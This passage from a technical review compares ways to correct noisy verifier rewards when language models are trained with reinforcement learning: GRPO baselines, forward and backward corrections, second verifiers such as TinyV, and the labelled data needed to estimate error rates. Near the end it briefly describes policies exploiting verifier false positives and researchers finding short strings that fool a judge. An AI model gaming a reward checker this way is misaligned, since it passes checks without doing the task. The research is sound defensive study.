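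But the weight equals r − (1 − FNR), so this is an ordinary policy gradient with 1 − FNR as the baseline. Any other constant baseline would give the same average direction, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. The choice of baseline affects noise and clipping, and this one lets the model learn from groups that GRPO discards. If the FNR is 0.2 and the verifier rejects all eight outputs in a group, each output gets a weight of −0.8 instead of zero.

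The tests nevertheless show large gains. In one, Cai and colleagues set the false-negative rate at 5 or 45 percent, depending on the answer's format, and the false-positive rate at 20 percent. The same answer always got the same verdict. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3 percent on six maths benchmarks before training, 17.6 percent after training without correction, 31.2 percent with the backward correction and 31.9 percent with the forward correction.

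J was at least 0.35 for every format, so uncorrected training should have improved the model. Instead, the model got worse, and corrections that amount to a change of scale or baseline produced a large recovery. These results suggest that much of the damage came from how ordinary GRPO normalizes noisy groups. A run with neither that normalization nor any correction would test this, but the main comparisons don't include one. The scale does seem to have some effect, because the backward correction worked less well when Cai and colleagues overestimated the error rates. Wrong estimates hardly affected the forward correction.

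Noisy rewards can also damage abilities that training doesn't target. Llama-3.2-3B's score on a set of school science questions fell from 73.9 to 43.9 after training on maths with uncorrected rewards, but stayed at about 74 with either correction.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) justify a similar correction in *Noise-corrected GRPO* with a proof confirming the earlier result that noise lowers final accuracy under a KL penalty. By the exponential tilting formula, if the reference model is right 20 percent of the time and β is 0.2, the optimal policy is right 97 percent of the time with a clean reward and 89 percent with a noisy reward at J = 0.7. Dividing the noisy reward by J restores the 97 percent. Lowering β to 0.14 without changing the reward has the same effect, provided that J is the same for every prompt.

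The losses without a correction ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points and depended partly on the set-up. Gupta and Joshi note that these runs left out clipping, and that restoring it raised the noisy baseline by about 6 points in a short test. El Mansouri and colleagues report that, with real reward models instead of artificial noise, the correction added up to 6.7 points in maths and 1.5 in code. In some runs with artificial noise, the corrected model beat the one trained on clean rewards, which would not be expected if the correction only restored the clean signal. Wang and colleagues saw the same result in some games and suspect that leftover noise makes the agent explore more.

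### The labels behind an error rate

El Mansouri and colleagues estimate the error rates of their reward models on a set of labelled outputs. The number of labels needed depends on J. To estimate J to within 10 percent of its value with 95 percent confidence, a designer needs about 200 correct and 200 wrong outputs if the false-positive rate is 20 percent and the false-negative rate is 10 percent. If both rates are 45 percent, J is 0.1 and the designer needs about 19,000 of each. The correction therefore needs more labels when J is small, which is also when it changes the reward most.

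The verifier's error rates can also change as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without an answer key that rejected 68 percent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 percent of a stronger model's. If the false-negative rate were 10 percent for both models, J (1 minus the false-positive and false-negative rates) would fall from 0.58 with the weak model to 0.07 with the stronger one.

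Cai and colleagues therefore estimate the false-negative rate continuously. They send a random tenth of the answers that a rule-based checker rejects to TinyV, a language-model verifier with 1.5 billion parameters. Suppose the checker accepts 400 of 1,024 answers and TinyV overturns 10 of the 62 rejections it sees. That implies about 100 false negatives among all 624 rejections, and a false-negative rate of about 100 ÷ (100 + 400) = 20 percent. The estimate assumes that TinyV's judgments are correct and that the checker never accepts a wrong answer.

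The table gives average accuracy on the six benchmarks with natural verifier errors. "Appeals" means the model is rewarded for answers that TinyV overturns, without a correction to the update.

| Model | Before training | Rules only | Appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
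| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The correction improved on rules alone by 1.4 to 2.4 points. For the smallest Qwen model, over 80 percent of the gain came from two competition sets of 30 problems each, and accuracy fell slightly on two of the other four benchmarks.

That model's run called TinyV 8,255 times, on about 9.3 percent of its answers. Since only a tenth of rejections went to TinyV, the checker must have rejected about 93 percent of the answers. TinyV overturned 27 percent of the rejections it saw. If both figures hold for the whole run, wrongly rejected answers made up about 26 percent of all answers by TinyV's verdicts, compared with 10.4 percent for a rule-based checker on MATH-500. The estimated false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that were rejected, was then nearly 80 percent. Either the checker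 rejected most of the correct answers in training or TinyV accepted many wrong ones. The forward correction may have worked anyway because it is insensitive to its estimate of this rate.

### Errors that a rate cannot describe

Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys, which came from the model's own mistakes, even when it used the true noise rates. If half the keys are wrong, for example, the average false-negative rate is 50 percent, so the forward correction gives every accepted output +0.5 and every rejected one −0.5. On a problem with a wrong key, the correct answer then gets −0.5 and the model's most common mistake gets +0.5.

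The backward correction would increase the harm. If the model's usual mistakes bring the average false-positive rate to 15 percent, J is 0.35, and the correction widens the gap in favour of the mistake from 1 to about 2.9. A designer would have to know which problems are affected to reverse the sign on them, and could then replace the keys instead. Rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked.

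Nobody has tested either correction against false positives that a policy can trigger. Cai and colleagues' own analysis shows that some bias remains uncorrected in that case, because the errors depend on the same features of an answer that training makes more or less likely. They recommend making the verifier harder to fool, in addition to correcting the errors.

### Replacing the verifier

A second verifier adds information that a formula cannot. Gupta and Joshi report that running TinyV as a second verifier whenever a rule-based checker rejects an answer raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6 percent longer. Huang and colleagues' combined verifier raised accuracy by 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7 percent.

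A run with rules alone could do 1,257 steps in the time the combined verifier needs for 1,000. The extra steps probably wouldn't close the gap, since further training didn't close it. For false negatives of this kind, better verdicts seem to help more than additional samples.

In Cai and colleagues' experiments, appeals without a correction did worse than rules alone for three of the four models, even though the appeals used the same TinyV. The appeals covered only a tenth of the rejections, so they could remove at most a tenth of the false negatives, and a correct answer in an unusual format earned its reward only occasionally.

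Another verifier, xVerify, classified answers far more accurately than a common rule-based checker, but Gupta and Joshi report that it improved training by only 0.8 points. TinyV's false-positive rate is unreported, so a policy trained for longer might learn to exploit false positives.

Some work on verifiers does address exploitable errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers searched for short strings that fooled a judge and fine-tuned the judge to reject them. The fine-tuning prevented all eight collapses that had occurred on two datasets, but a new search still found strings that the improved judge accepted 8.75 to 31 percent of the time. Wu and Tang's method also targets exploits, but it reduces the advantages of shortcut rollouts and leaves the verifier unchanged.

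### What each method recovered

| Method | Errors tested | Extra information | Extra compute | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surrogate rewards (Wang and colleagues) | Random | Error rates, or repeated rewards | Very little | Atari total up 80.8% on uncorrected training |
| Reward critic (Chen and colleagues) | Random, many reward levels | None in the general version | One or more extra networks | Best or nearly best return in 44 of 48 cases |
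| Corrupt-state detection (Mancuso and colleagues) | Isolated permanent faults | Distance between states | Comparing and sorting states | All true reward, for 1.8 to 2.1 times the clean episodes |
| Forward correction (Cai and colleagues) | Random, format-dependent, natural | False-negative rate | TinyV on about 9% of answers in one run | 1.4 to 2.4 points over rules |
| Noise correction (El Mansouri and colleagues) | Random, real reward models | Labelled outputs | Scoring those outputs | Up to 6.7 points in maths, 1.5 in code |
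| TinyV on every rejection | Natural false negatives | Second verifier | 6% per step | 2.6 to 2.8 points |
| Combined verifier | Natural false negatives | Second verifier | 25.7% of training time | 2.3 points |
| Judge trained on known exploits | Exploitable false positives | Strings that fool the judge | Search and fine-tuning | No collapses, where eight had occurred |

Only Mancuso and colleagues counted the samples needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Wang and colleagues' theorem gives only an upper bound on the number of samples, and their experiments report scores. Cai and colleagues say the forward correction converges fastest but do not give the number of rollouts it needs to match a clean run. The other results are final returns, final accuracy or the absence of a collapse.

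Converting a gain in final accuracy into samples requires the learning curves. If a clean run is still improving by one point per 1,000 rollouts when training ends, two recovered points correspond to about 2,000 rollouts. If it has levelled off, more rollouts would not have produced them. For most of the language-model results with natural errors, even the share of the lost accuracy that a method recovers is unknown, because there was no run on a fully correct reward to compare with.
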